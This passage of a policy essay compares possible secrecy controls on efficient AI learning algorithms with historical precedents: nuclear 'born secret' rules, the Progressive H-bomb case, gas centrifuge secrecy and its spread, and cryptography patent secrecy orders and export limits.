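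The pathogen policy has one provision for results that nobody predicted. A federally funded scientist whose work begins to look like dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise the change can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. An equivalent duty might have worked for mousepox, because dead vaccinated mice were an obvious warning. The transformer's inventors would have had to recognise a high translation score and a short training time as a reason to stop.

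## Nuclear permits and the secrecy of atomic ideas

A physicist can tell without any forecasting whether her experiment needs a nuclear reactor, and if it does, the reactor must be licensed. American atomic law also has separate, much stranger rules for information. They can make it a crime for her to publish an idea she had by herself, without government money or access to secret documents.

### Licensing a university reactor

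The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a monopoly over reactors and their fuel. A new Act in 1954 let private organisations run reactors under licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now licenses 29 research and test reactors in 21 states, mostly at universities.

An applicant first asks for a construction permit and submits a safety analysis of the design, the site and possible accidents. Abilene Christian University in Texas has received one for a molten salt reactor. Before starting the reactor, the university will also need an operating licence, for which NRC staff examine the final design and operating plans.

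The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has held an operating licence since June 1958. The NRC's *Operating Nuclear Research and Test Reactors* lists it as number R-37, for a 6,000-kilowatt reactor. Supervision continues for as long as the reactor runs. The people at the controls need personal licences and must requalify. According to the NRC's *Inspection Reports for Research and Test Reactors*, inspectors also look at staff responsibilities, design changes, radiation protection, maintenance, fuel handling and experiments. The licence holder must also have a security plan. According to the NRC's *Non-Power Facilities*, the security requirements become stricter depending on the type of fuel and the amount of radioactive material.

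Even small reactors need a licence. Idaho State University must have one for a reactor that produces 5 watts, about as much as an LED bulb uses, just as the University of Missouri must for a reactor two million times as powerful. Regulators can be this thorough because reactors are few and nobody builds one by accident.

Reactor licensing does not cover theoretical work. A physicist may design a better reactor on paper without the NRC's permission, but rules about information determine whether she may show the design to anyone.

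### Information that is secret from the start

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the 1946 Act would have let scientists publish basic research freely and would have controlled only "related technical information". It treated a result as science and the process for achieving it as technique. Congress could not make this distinction work, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened the case for secrecy. The final Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The 1954 Act added the design of weapons and changed little else in the definition.

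Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, so people call it "born secret" or "born classified". Ordinarily, information is classified only if an official decides that it is secret and the government owns or controls it, but Restricted Data requires neither. Goodale (1979) pointed out in the newspaper column *'Born Classified'* that the government did not even have to show that anyone had leaked anything.

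According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a private person may produce Restricted Data but may not communicate it to anyone without authorisation. In principle, she might not even be allowed to keep her own notes. By 1980, the penalty for disclosing such data was up to ten years in prison if she had reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country, and up to life if she intended that.

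Neither Act says outright that it covers private work. In 1947 the Attorney General concluded that the law probably did, but suggested that Congress remove the doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source or origin". Congress never added them, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the main account of how officials applied the law.

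Since everything in the category starts out secret, officials have to keep deciding what to release. Under the 1946 Act they could release only data whose publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". The 1954 Act relaxed this test, allowing them to release data if publication posed no "undue risk". The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme until 1975, also saw no point in withholding what other countries had already published.

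The Commission's first large release, in August 1948, freed mathematics, instruments and most physical and biological research, but not work on weapons, the fission process or the properties of elements above atomic number 90. Uranium is number 92 and plutonium 94, so research on both stayed secret. Scientists could check this part of the boundary against a periodic table, but no comparable table exists for learning algorithms.

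Even with these releases, the rules discouraged outsiders. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that only the declassification staff knew for certain what was public, so others dared publish only what they knew to be stale. He also said secrecy was holding back the teaching of advanced students. An expert panel had recommended in 1956 that only information about nuclear weapons should be born secret, but Congress left the definition as it was.

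### An attempt to license private ideas

For most of the 1950s, the secrecy of privately produced data was rarely an issue, because companies that wanted the Commission's data had to accept its secrecy rules. Then several firms started their own research on gas centrifuges, which are used to enrich uranium. In 1963 the Commission's staff proposed a regulation, Part 26, requiring a permit for anyone who wanted to share privately produced Restricted Data. An AI research licence that required review before publication would work similarly.

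Lawyers spent five years on Part 26. Wayne Barrett, at the Justice Department, doubted that Congress would have taken such a drastic step without saying so. When the Commission published a draft in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called it an unconstitutional interference with free speech, and others complained that its categories were vague. The drafters tried sharper definitions, but some of their colleagues objected that these left too many loopholes. The commissioners deferred the rule again in January 1969 and never adopted it.

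They fell back on "no-fund contracts", in which a company received no money but agreed to keep its results secret. The company's consent avoided most of the legal doubts, but the arrangement depended on the company wanting the government's goodwill.

### KMS Fusion

Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, consulted the Commission about an idea for generating power by nuclear fusion. The company planned to fire lasers at a tiny pellet of hydrogen isotopes. The surface would boil away, and the resulting pressure would squeeze the centre until the nuclei fused. A hydrogen bomb also compresses its fuel, so the research came close to weapon design.

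Keith Brueckner, the physicist behind the idea, recalled in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008) that the Commission told him in 1969 that his work was classified and that he must stop. He and Keeve Siegel, the head of KMS, took the matter to the commissioners, who eventually let the company proceed in secret. Brueckner thought the Commission had treated him fairly and had delayed him by only a few months. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, notes that the letters from the time give a different impression.

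Government scientists had already had a similar idea. The Livermore weapons laboratory had a classified laser fusion programme by 1963, according to *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy* (Mehlhorn, 2024). Brueckner said he had not known about it, but it is not clear that he reached the idea independently. He had learned how hydrogen bombs work as a consultant at Los Alamos in 1953, and he had done his first laser calculations with a grant from the Commission. A Los Alamos physicist accused him of stealing the idea. Because both programmes were secret, outsiders could not judge who was right.

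Secrecy also gave the government's own scientists an advantage. Inverse reports that Brueckner's patent applications led officials to declassify some of the early Livermore work, and the Livermore team published an article in *Nature* in 1972. Brueckner was upset that it contained things the rules had prevented him from saying.

KMS announced in May 1974 that its pellets had produced neutrons, which Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974) reported as a sign of fusion. The company promised electricity for the grid within ten years. But its early calculations had underestimated the laser energy it needed about a thousandfold, and Brueckner left that year. GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978) describes the firm's work from 1976 as a government contractor. The plan failed far more because of physical obstacles than because of secrecy. The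 Commission had only tried to control who learned about the research, not to end it permanently, so the case is weak evidence about whether classification could stop a discovery.

### SILEX

SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a method of enriching uranium, is a better example of a private idea. Australian scientists developed it in 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, at higher concentrations, a bomb.

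On 26 June 2001 the US Department of Energy announced that certain privately produced information about a laser process was Restricted Data. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called the decision a highly unusual infringement of free speech and the first of its kind in over twenty years. Secrecy News later described the decision as unique, but corrected this after an official remembered at least one other case, involving a similar laser technology.

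Quist notes that regulations from 1998 required the Secretary of Energy or the deputy to decide personally and in writing before the department classified private information as Restricted Data. They also barred officials from classifying anything if there was significant doubt about the need. Quist questions whether the Act allows this discretion, since the Act makes the information secret without any decision. In practice, the SILEX information became secret when a senior official signed a document, nine years after the invention.

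The delay was tolerable because a firm that hopes to sell an enrichment process already wants to keep the details from competitors. Australia also cooperated. Newsfile's *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, which gives the company's version, says that the Australian and American governments signed an agreement in May 2000 to allow commercial use in the United States, and that both classified the technology the following year. Without Australia's help, American officials would have had little power over scientists working in Sydney.

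The NRC later licensed a SILEX plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, even though the technology was classified. Arms control groups, including FAS, objected because they thought the process itself would make it easier for nuclear weapons to spread.

An AI company with a much more efficient learning algorithm might behave like the owners of SILEX, because it would want to keep the method from rivals and would need the government's approval for other things. An academic who wants credit for the discovery has an incentive to publish it.

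### The hydrogen bomb article

Publishers had usually done what the Commission asked. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked officials to check its accuracy. The magazine wanted to show readers that official secrecy gave them a false sense of security. Officials said that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and in March the government asked a court to stop publication.

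Such a ban is called a prior restraint, and American courts presume heavily against it. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court struck down an order against a newspaper, but accepted that a wartime government could block publication of the sailing dates of troopships. In 1971 the Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice Byron White gave weight to the lack of any law passed by Congress to authorise a ban.

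In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin decided that *The Progressive*'s article met this test. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers because the article was technical, not historical, and because the Atomic Energy Act allowed courts to issue injunctions. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but found that the article contained vital concepts missing from the public literature, which might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches. He reasoned that a wrong decision against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but that a wrong decision against the government might contribute to a nuclear war. On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, to last until a full trial.

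In June, the magazine again asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the injunction. Two government reports on bomb design had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years, and both sides agreed that one of them revealed all three concepts that officials considered essential. The court still kept the injunction in place, reasoning that officials had declassified the reports by mistake and that this had not put them in the public domain.

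In August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent members of Congress and several newspapers a letter with much the same information as Morland's article. The government got a court order against a student paper in Berkeley on 15 September. The next day the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter. Officials had not known that the paper had a copy. The government dropped its case on 17 September, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The court orders against the magazine had been in force for about six months.

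Because the case ended this way, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit never ruled on the injunction. Its entry for *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only a dismissal. It therefore remains unsettled whether Congress can make a private citizen's own idea secret, and whether the Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data covers publication in a magazine. No higher court considered the government's most ambitious argument, that someone can create a secret by combining public facts in a new way. In a 1980 settlement, the government agreed not to prosecute anyone, but the defendants still had to pay about $250,000 in legal costs.

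### Whether a learning algorithm could be born secret

Congress could copy the Atomic Energy Act and declare all data on drastically more efficient learning algorithms secret from the moment they exist. This would solve one problem with the pathogen policies, since officials would not have to predict a result before the law applied. However, researchers would have to recognise such a result themselves, and would risk prison if they failed to.

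The circumstances in 1946 were unusually favourable to such a law because nearly everyone with detailed knowledge of the bomb had worked for a secret government project. The documents were already classified, and Congress only had to keep them that way. Much of the knowledge behind AI, by contrast, is already public. Google published the transformer, universities teach the mathematics, and companies around the world sell products built with these methods. A law that covered existing methods would make textbooks illegal and require the government either to give security clearances to hundreds of thousands of people or to put them out of work.

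A country that learned how a bomb worked still needed uranium or plutonium and a large industry to build one. The governments that agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 set up controls on these materials, and the House Committee on Government Operations took this as a concession that the knowledge was effectively public. The equivalent material for AI is computer chips, but controlling them would not protect anyone after a leak if the algorithm needed only one gaming card.

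This could make a judge more willing to ban publication of a working program than of Morland's article, because readers could run the program at once. But the government's evidence would probably be weaker. By 1979 the United States had known for decades that hydrogen bombs worked. With a learning algorithm, the government might have to prove irreparable harm from a program that had so far solved only toy puzzles. Judge Warren found that intelligent experts disagreed completely about a weapon that already existed, and experts would surely disagree more about such a program.

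A licence to run experiments would be easier to defend in court than a licence to publish, since it would restrict what researchers do with computers more than what they say. Congress could also imitate the no-fund contracts by having companies agree to keep specified discoveries secret in exchange for government contracts or access to official computing facilities. Under either approach, someone would still be free to publish an idea she had worked out on paper.

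The best reply to these objections is that a law could cover only new advances and leave already published methods alone. Atomic secrecy began this way, and its history suggests that a secret can be worth keeping even when the basic science is public. News of the discovery of fission spread around the world in early 1939, and physicists in the United States started withholding new results in 1940. One of these was a measurement indicating that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American figure.

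But early in 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing in American and British journals. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. AI researchers post their papers and code so freely that a similar gap would be at least as noticeable.

The physicists of 1940 also knew what to hide, because they were all trying to find out whether a chain reaction was possible. A lawmaker who wants to cover only new advances in AI must define what counts as new. An efficient learning algorithm might be a new combination of ten published techniques, each of which anyone may legally explain. To keep the combination secret, the government would have to argue, as it did against *The Progressive*, that a combination of public facts can be restricted, and it would be relying on one district judge's preliminary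 ruling.

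## The gas centrifuge as a more efficient method that spread

In the 1960s the United States tried to keep the gas centrifuge secret. It enriched uranium with roughly a tenth of the electricity of the existing method, and it could fit in an ordinary building instead of a plant far too large to hide. A very efficient learning algorithm would similarly make it possible to do with a few chips in an office what now takes a giant data centre.

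### How centrifuges save energy and space

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors mostly need 2 to 4 per cent, and bombs need much more. The older enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules gather near the wall.

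In their 1973 article *Supplying enriched uranium*, Abajian and Fishman report that one pass through a barrier changes the ratio of light to heavy uranium by at most 0.4 per cent. A diffusion plant therefore repeats the step thousands of times, with pumps throughout. An early centrifuge changed the ratio by 10 to 20 per cent in one step. Abajian and Fishman estimate that a centrifuge plant uses 10 to 15 per cent as much power as a similar diffusion plant. They worked for a company that was developing centrifuges, but other figures are consistent with theirs.

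Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), somewhat as AI researchers measure training in FLOP. At full capacity, the three American diffusion plants used 6,000 megawatts to produce 17.2 million SWU a year:

6,000 MW × 8,760 hours ÷ 17.2 million SWU ≈ 3,060 kilowatt-hours per SWU

Waters (2003), in *The American Gas Centrifuge*, reports that a small machine tested in Virginia in the late 1950s produced 0.45 SWU a year on less than 10 watts:

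10 W × 8,760 hours ÷ 0.45 SWU ≈ 195 kilowatt-hours per SWU

That is about a sixteenth as much, although it leaves out the rest of the plant. Expressed in the same way as the gains in algorithmic efficiency, these figures give a g between 7 and 16, compared with an estimated 7.2 for the transformer.

The centrifuge also worked on a small scale. Operators could add centrifuges a few at a time, whereas diffusion was economical only in enormous plants. A method that saved 90 per cent of the power, but only in a plant covering dozens of acres, would have caused much less alarm. Some gains in algorithmic efficiency similarly appear only in large training runs.

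*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes a comparison by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear security specialist at MIT. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres and employed 12,000 people at its peak. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator, and make enough material for one bomb a year. The two plants had very different outputs, but a government that wanted only a few bombs did not need a plant with Oak Ridge's output.

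Power consumption had been a useful clue for intelligence agencies. *Zippe’s Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) mentions that the CIA once studied a published photograph of a Soviet electrical station, worked out where the power was going and found an unknown diffusion plant. A small centrifuge plant's power use would not stand out in this way. In 1961 a chemist at Oak Ridge advised the government that the chances of finding a deliberately hidden one were "very poor".

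### Gernot Zippe's machine

American scientists had tried centrifuges first. In 1941 the government gave Jesse Beams's centrifuge project at the University of Virginia nearly four times as much money as it gave to gaseous diffusion. The machines kept breaking down, and officials ended the work in January 1944.

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, helped solve the problem while a prisoner in the Soviet Union, in a group led by Max Steenbeck. Kemp's *The End of Manhattan* (2012), which Wellerstein summarises, argues that their solutions relied mostly on engineering from around 1900. If so, Beams could have made the centrifuge work during the war, and the American bomb project missed a workable method despite its large budget. A regulator who watched only the leading AI companies could likewise miss an efficient algorithm that those companies had overlooked.

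Within four years of his release by the Soviet authorities in 1956, Zippe had taken the method from the Soviet Union to the United States and West Germany. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) says that American officials brought him to Washington in 1957 to explain the Soviet machine. In 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission hired him to reproduce it at Beams's university. The project was unclassified, and its reports included diagrams and photographs. Zippe returned to Germany in July 1960 and joined Degussa, a company that was making centrifuges experimentally, according to Time's *Atoms at Retail*.

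### The secrecy agreement of 1960

The Commission had declassified much of its own centrifuge research, but officials could still classify technology that "could reasonably be used for the production of large quantities of U-235". To apply this test, they had to predict what the technology might do. In December 1959 the Commission's director of classification argued that centrifuges were close to meeting it. He warned in *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge* (Marshall, 1959) that the design could give an unfriendly nation a way to separate isotopes with little energy. One of the illustrated Virginia reports was already five months old by then.

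American secrecy alone would have achieved little, because Dutch and West German scientists were also making progress and publishing results. Officials estimated that about 20 countries could build a centrifuge plant. Secretary of State Christian Herter wanted the allies to classify their work. John McCone, who chaired the Commission, doubted that anyone could control the secret but thought it was "worth trying".

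In *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, Burr (2015) reconstructs the negotiations from declassified papers. An American team visited West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain in July 1960. The Germans were more willing than the Americans had expected, but they had promised not to make nuclear weapons and feared that secret research would look like a breach. German law also prevented them from classifying information that the British or Dutch left open, so all the governments had to act together. The American guide to what should be secret covered the design of whole plants and of new and improved machines, including any that could exceed a stated speed. Scientists could apply a speed limit much more easily than the earlier test of reasonable use.

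The guide applied mainly to future work. British officials pointed out that someone could probably use what was already public to enrich uranium for weapons, though inefficiently. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, answered a similar concern by saying that the practical know-how had not been published and might be the key.

The talks were supposed to be confidential, but a trade magazine soon reported them. On 11 October *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* put the story on their front pages, and one headline read "U.S. Asks Secrecy on `Cheap' A-Bomb". People who had never heard of the centrifuge learned that the American government considered it a short cut to a bomb.

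West Germany announced its decision to classify that month, and the Netherlands followed early in 1961. The unwritten understanding became known as the "gentlemen's agreement". Wellerstein argues that American controls left European scientists freer to work on centrifuges than Americans without a security clearance. That was true before the agreement, but Burr's account shows that the European governments then imposed secrecy too. The agreement came too late to keep the method from China, the country that most worried Marshall, because Moscow had already given China the technology without the Americans' knowledge.

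The best evidence that secrecy bought time is a 1964 study by Union Carbide, a company that worked for the Commission. It estimated how long a country would need to build a small secret plant that could produce enough uranium for a weapon:

| Type of country | Without knowledge of American work | With some knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced industrial, such as Sweden or Japan | 8 years | 5 years |
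| Less industrial, such as Brazil or India | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Little industry, such as Egypt or Peru | Could not do it alone | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

On these estimates, secrecy would have delayed a country with some industry by two or three years. Union Carbide's own experience suggests that these forecasts may have been too long. Its team of no more than 15 people started from the Soviet design in 1960, and within 15 months it had learned to make every component and had a group of linked centrifuges working. The team had Zippe's results and an employer that already ran the Oak Ridge plant, so a country starting from nothing would have taken longer.

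### The end of private research in 1967

Meanwhile, some American companies were funding their own centrifuge research. The Commission never adopted Part 26, the proposed permit for sharing privately produced Restricted Data, but by late 1965 it had restricted companies' access to its latest centrifuge data. A task force reported around January 1967 that the technology could help more countries get the bomb, and get it sooner. It supported continued secrecy but conceded that a country might make "significant progress" from unclassified sources.

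In 1967 the Commission decided to end private centrifuge research. People in the nuclear industry complained that suppressing such work was contrary to the American way of doing business. The decision was easy to understand because a company only had to know whether an experiment concerned centrifuges, not predict whether it would be dangerous. There were also few people to supervise. No more than 600 Americans had ever held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and about half a million for nuclear weapons. Restrictions on algorithm research would be harder to understand and would require supervising more people.

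The Commission let its own contractors keep working on the centrifuge, and Waters reports that within ten years they had machines with a hundred times the output of Zippe's. Much of the increase came from making the machines bigger, so energy efficiency did not improve a hundredfold. A comparable policy for AI would forbid private laboratories to look for better algorithms while a government project continued the search. This might keep the results from the public, but it would not delay their discovery if the government project was good enough.

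The policy lasted about four years. Around 1971 the government decided that private companies should build the next enrichment plants, and it later gave seven of them access to classified information. Demand for reactor fuel was about to exceed the capacity of the old plants. Europeans were also preparing to sell enriched uranium. Until then, nearly every customer outside the communist countries had bought it from the United States.

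### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to pool their centrifuge research and build plants together, in the consortium that became Urenco. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole blueprints from the consortium's Dutch operation. His theft alone defeated the gentlemen's agreement, which had lasted about 15 years.

Khan still had to turn the drawings into a working plant, so his organisation used secret purchasing networks to buy equipment that also had civilian uses. Within a few years, Pakistan had a hidden enrichment plant at Kahuta. The United States and its allies tried to slow the project, but the National Security Archive calls their effort half-hearted, because Cold War priorities came first. Its failure does not show how well a determined export policy would have worked.

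*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how the technology spread from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A. Q. Khan's network gave Iran designs and equipment in the 1980s and 1990s. The historian Feroz Khan thinks this gave Iran a head start. Kemp disagrees, arguing that Iran would have done better with the simpler kind of machine that Zippe had developed. If Kemp is right, the leak to Iran mattered less than it seemed, because Iran could have learned to build a simpler machine from older sources.

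### Kemp's case against relying on controls

Kemp concluded in 2012 that at least 20 countries had built or acquired centrifuge technology and that almost any state could do so. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) supports this with the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and with once-secret American and British studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) counts 21 separate programmes in the research. Kemp argues that nearly all states could make a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. According to MIT News, he found that existing non-proliferation policies would not have prevented the past programmes.

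Kemp concludes that technology-focused institutions will be inadequate and that governments should do more to reduce the desire for nuclear weapons. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* describes this as a call to rebalance policy rather than abandon controls. It also says one article is unlikely to settle a question that has divided American experts since 1945.

A gap in the historical record favours Kemp's conclusion. Historians can study the countries that started centrifuge programmes, but they can't nearly as easily identify those that never started because the equipment looked too hard to get. Supporters of export controls can also argue that a few years' delay is valuable even if a country eventually succeeds, because its government may fall or sign a treaty in that time. Secret purchases also give intelligence agencies something to look for.

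A second reply is that most countries able to build the bomb have chosen not to. The American studies of the 1960s listed Sweden, Japan, West Germany and Brazil as countries that could build centrifuge plants, and none of them made nuclear weapons. This makes the spread of the technology less worrying, but it is at least as much evidence for Kemp's emphasis on motives as for the value of controls.

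Such restraint would be harder to rely on with an algorithm. If each actor able to misuse a technology independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of abstaining, the chance that 20 capable governments all abstain is 0.999^20, or about 98 per cent. Among 20,000 capable people, a number within the range Steven Byrnes expects, about 20 would misuse it. Threats and the risk of losing allies can also restrain governments, but diplomats cannot negotiate with thousands of anonymous programmers.

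### Copying a machine and copying an algorithm

Someone who steals a centrifuge blueprint must still make or buy rotors that survive very high speeds, obtain uranium, convert it into a gas and get many machines to work together. Each step takes time and involves objects that inspectors can find or customs officers can seize. Union Carbide's small team needed more than a year even with a working design to copy.

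Somebody who steals the code for a learning algorithm that needs only a gaming graphics card can run it the same day, which leaves nothing for export controls to block. Secrecy may have delayed the spread of centrifuges by two or three years because engineers had to work out the undisclosed details themselves. A published program already contains most of the comparable details of a learning algorithm.

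Kistemaker's point about know-how could still apply to an algorithm that worked only with carefully chosen data and settings that its inventors had not written down. A government could then gain some time by keeping the data and settings secret after the main idea had leaked. It would gain much less time this way with the compact algorithm that Byrnes expects, which would learn from experience with little help from its designers.

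## Patent secrecy orders and the control of cryptography research

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is probably the closest precedent for controlling a learning algorithm. An encryption method is mathematics, and anyone who understands it can program it on an ordinary computer. Between the 1970s and 2000, the US government tried to control such methods through secrecy orders on patent applications, voluntary review of academic papers, and export licences. In December 2026 it was considering new restrictions on code-breaking research at AI companies.

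### How a secrecy order works

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to disclose the contents of their patent applications. The Act made a similar wartime power permanent, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. The reference article *Invention Secrecy Act* reports that the patent office lifted 6,575 wartime orders after 1945, but nearly 2,400 orders were in force by 1951.

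Patent office staff check every new application for subjects that might affect national security and show the ones they pick out to the defence agencies, which include the armed forces and the Department of Energy. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order. When the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency only has to believe that publication "might" be harmful.

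While a secrecy order lasts, the inventor gets no patent and may not reveal the invention without permission. PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Comments on Updating Patent Secrecy and Export License Forms* adds that the patent office will not forward an international application. Each order lasts a year, but agencies can keep renewing it. In wartime or a declared national emergency, it can continue without annual renewal. Anyone who knowingly breaks an order can lose the right to a patent, be fined up to $10,000 and be imprisoned for up to two years.

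Inventors can claim compensation from the agency that asked for the order, for losses caused by the secrecy and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the two sides cannot agree on a sum, the inventor can sue. Losses are hard to prove, because nobody knows how well a product would have sold if customers had been allowed to hear of it.

The most recent figures, quoted in the video *Your patent sucks*, are 6,543 secrecy orders in effect and 18 new "John Doe" orders in fiscal 2025. Officials use that name for orders on inventions in which the government had no interest. The patent office gave the Federation of American Scientists (2017) a fuller breakdown for fiscal 2017. It issued 132 new orders that year, 39 of them John Doe orders, and rescinded 28, which brought the total to 5,784. With about 600,000 applications a year, roughly one in 4,500 led to an order.

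Most secrecy orders cover inventions developed with government support (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). John Doe orders raise harder questions about free speech because they stop people from discussing ideas the government neither paid for nor owns. Inventors also cannot tell in advance whether they are at risk because, according to the Federation of American Scientists, officials have not released the criteria they now use.

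The Act applies only to people who apply for a patent. A researcher who posts a new algorithm online commits no offence under it. American law allows her a year after publication to file an application, but a secrecy order would be pointless once the algorithm is public. Google filed its first patent application on the transformer in May 2017 and published the paper in June, so officials would have had only a few weeks to recognise its importance. The toy-model researchers whom Steven Byrnes worries about mostly do not seek patents.

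### The conflict of 1977 and 1978

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious research on cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications, had little reason to pay attention to university mathematicians. In November 1976, *New Directions in Cryptography*, by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, described how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over a line that others were listening to. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT followed in 1977 with a practical system, now called RSA.

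In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that published many of the papers on cryptography. He warned that the institute might be breaking the law. American export rules classed encryption equipment as a weapon and also covered technical data about it, so sending a journal abroad or letting foreigners attend a conference might require a licence. Meyer wrote as a member of the institute and did not mention his employer. The NSA said he had acted on his own.

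Nobody was prosecuted, but the letter had an effect. MIT temporarily stopped mailing copies of the RSA report to people who had requested it. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two papers on behalf of his students, because Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student. In May 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas they had developed privately, but the rules stayed in force.

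Two secrecy orders in April 1978 made the dispute worse. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device. The other went to Carl Nicolai and three partners near Seattle, who had invented a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios and hoped to sell it to the public. Davida's chancellor protested publicly, and officials withdrew his order in June. Nicolai's group went to the press and Congress and got their order lifted in October.

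No court ruled on the order in either case. Both inventors won because they attracted attention, which is a poor safeguard for people who are less well connected or more afraid of prison. Officials repeated the mistake in 1987, when they imposed a secrecy order on an identification method that Shamir and two colleagues had devised in Israel and already described at conferences. Taken literally, the order required three Israelis to keep their own work secret from foreigners, and officials soon cancelled it.

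### Voluntary review of papers

Bobby Inman, the admiral who ran the NSA from 1977 to 1981, wanted a less confrontational arrangement. He warned in a January 1979 speech that open publication could damage American code-breaking and the security of American codes. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, then set up a study group of academics and an NSA representative. In 1981 the group recommended that cryptographers voluntarily submit papers to the NSA before publication.

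The NSA would read a submitted manuscript quickly and say whether it wanted anything changed or left out, giving reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could ask a five-member committee for its opinion. The NSA director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from people nominated by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only advise. Authors did not have to submit papers, and those who did could still publish if the NSA or the committee objected.

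Davida, a member of the study group, dissented. He thought restraints on research would leave the public with weaker protection for its data. Many other cryptographers cooperated, partly because review was only a small burden and partly because they feared Congress might otherwise make review compulsory.

A 1989 case showed the limits of the NSA's influence over publication. Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox, had written a paper on fast encryption software, and the NSA asked Xerox not to release it. Someone who had received a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Voluntary review works only if everyone with a copy cooperates, and every reviewer or colleague who receives the paper is another person who could release it. A similar scheme for learning algorithms might still help prevent accidents, because a researcher could learn that her result was dangerous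 before publishing it.

### Export licences and why the government loosened them

The government had more power over products. Anyone who wanted to export encryption software needed a licence, and by the early 1990s companies could get one easily only if their software used short keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. Its length in bits determines how many possibilities an attacker has to try, and the usual limit for mass-market software was 40 bits:

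2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 possible keys

Netscape therefore sold its web browser in two versions, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for most foreigners. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted by the foreign version in about eight days, using some 120 workstations and a few larger machines. With the same equipment, trying every 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10^26 times as long as trying every 40-bit key. The government later allowed 56-bit keys under certain conditions, but in July 1998 campaigners broke one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

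A limit on key length is as easy to apply as a compute threshold, but cheaper computers made it obsolete. They also made the old export limit for supercomputers obsolete, because it came to cover harmless products. The key-length limit had the opposite problem, since the products it permitted became useless to customers who wanted real security.

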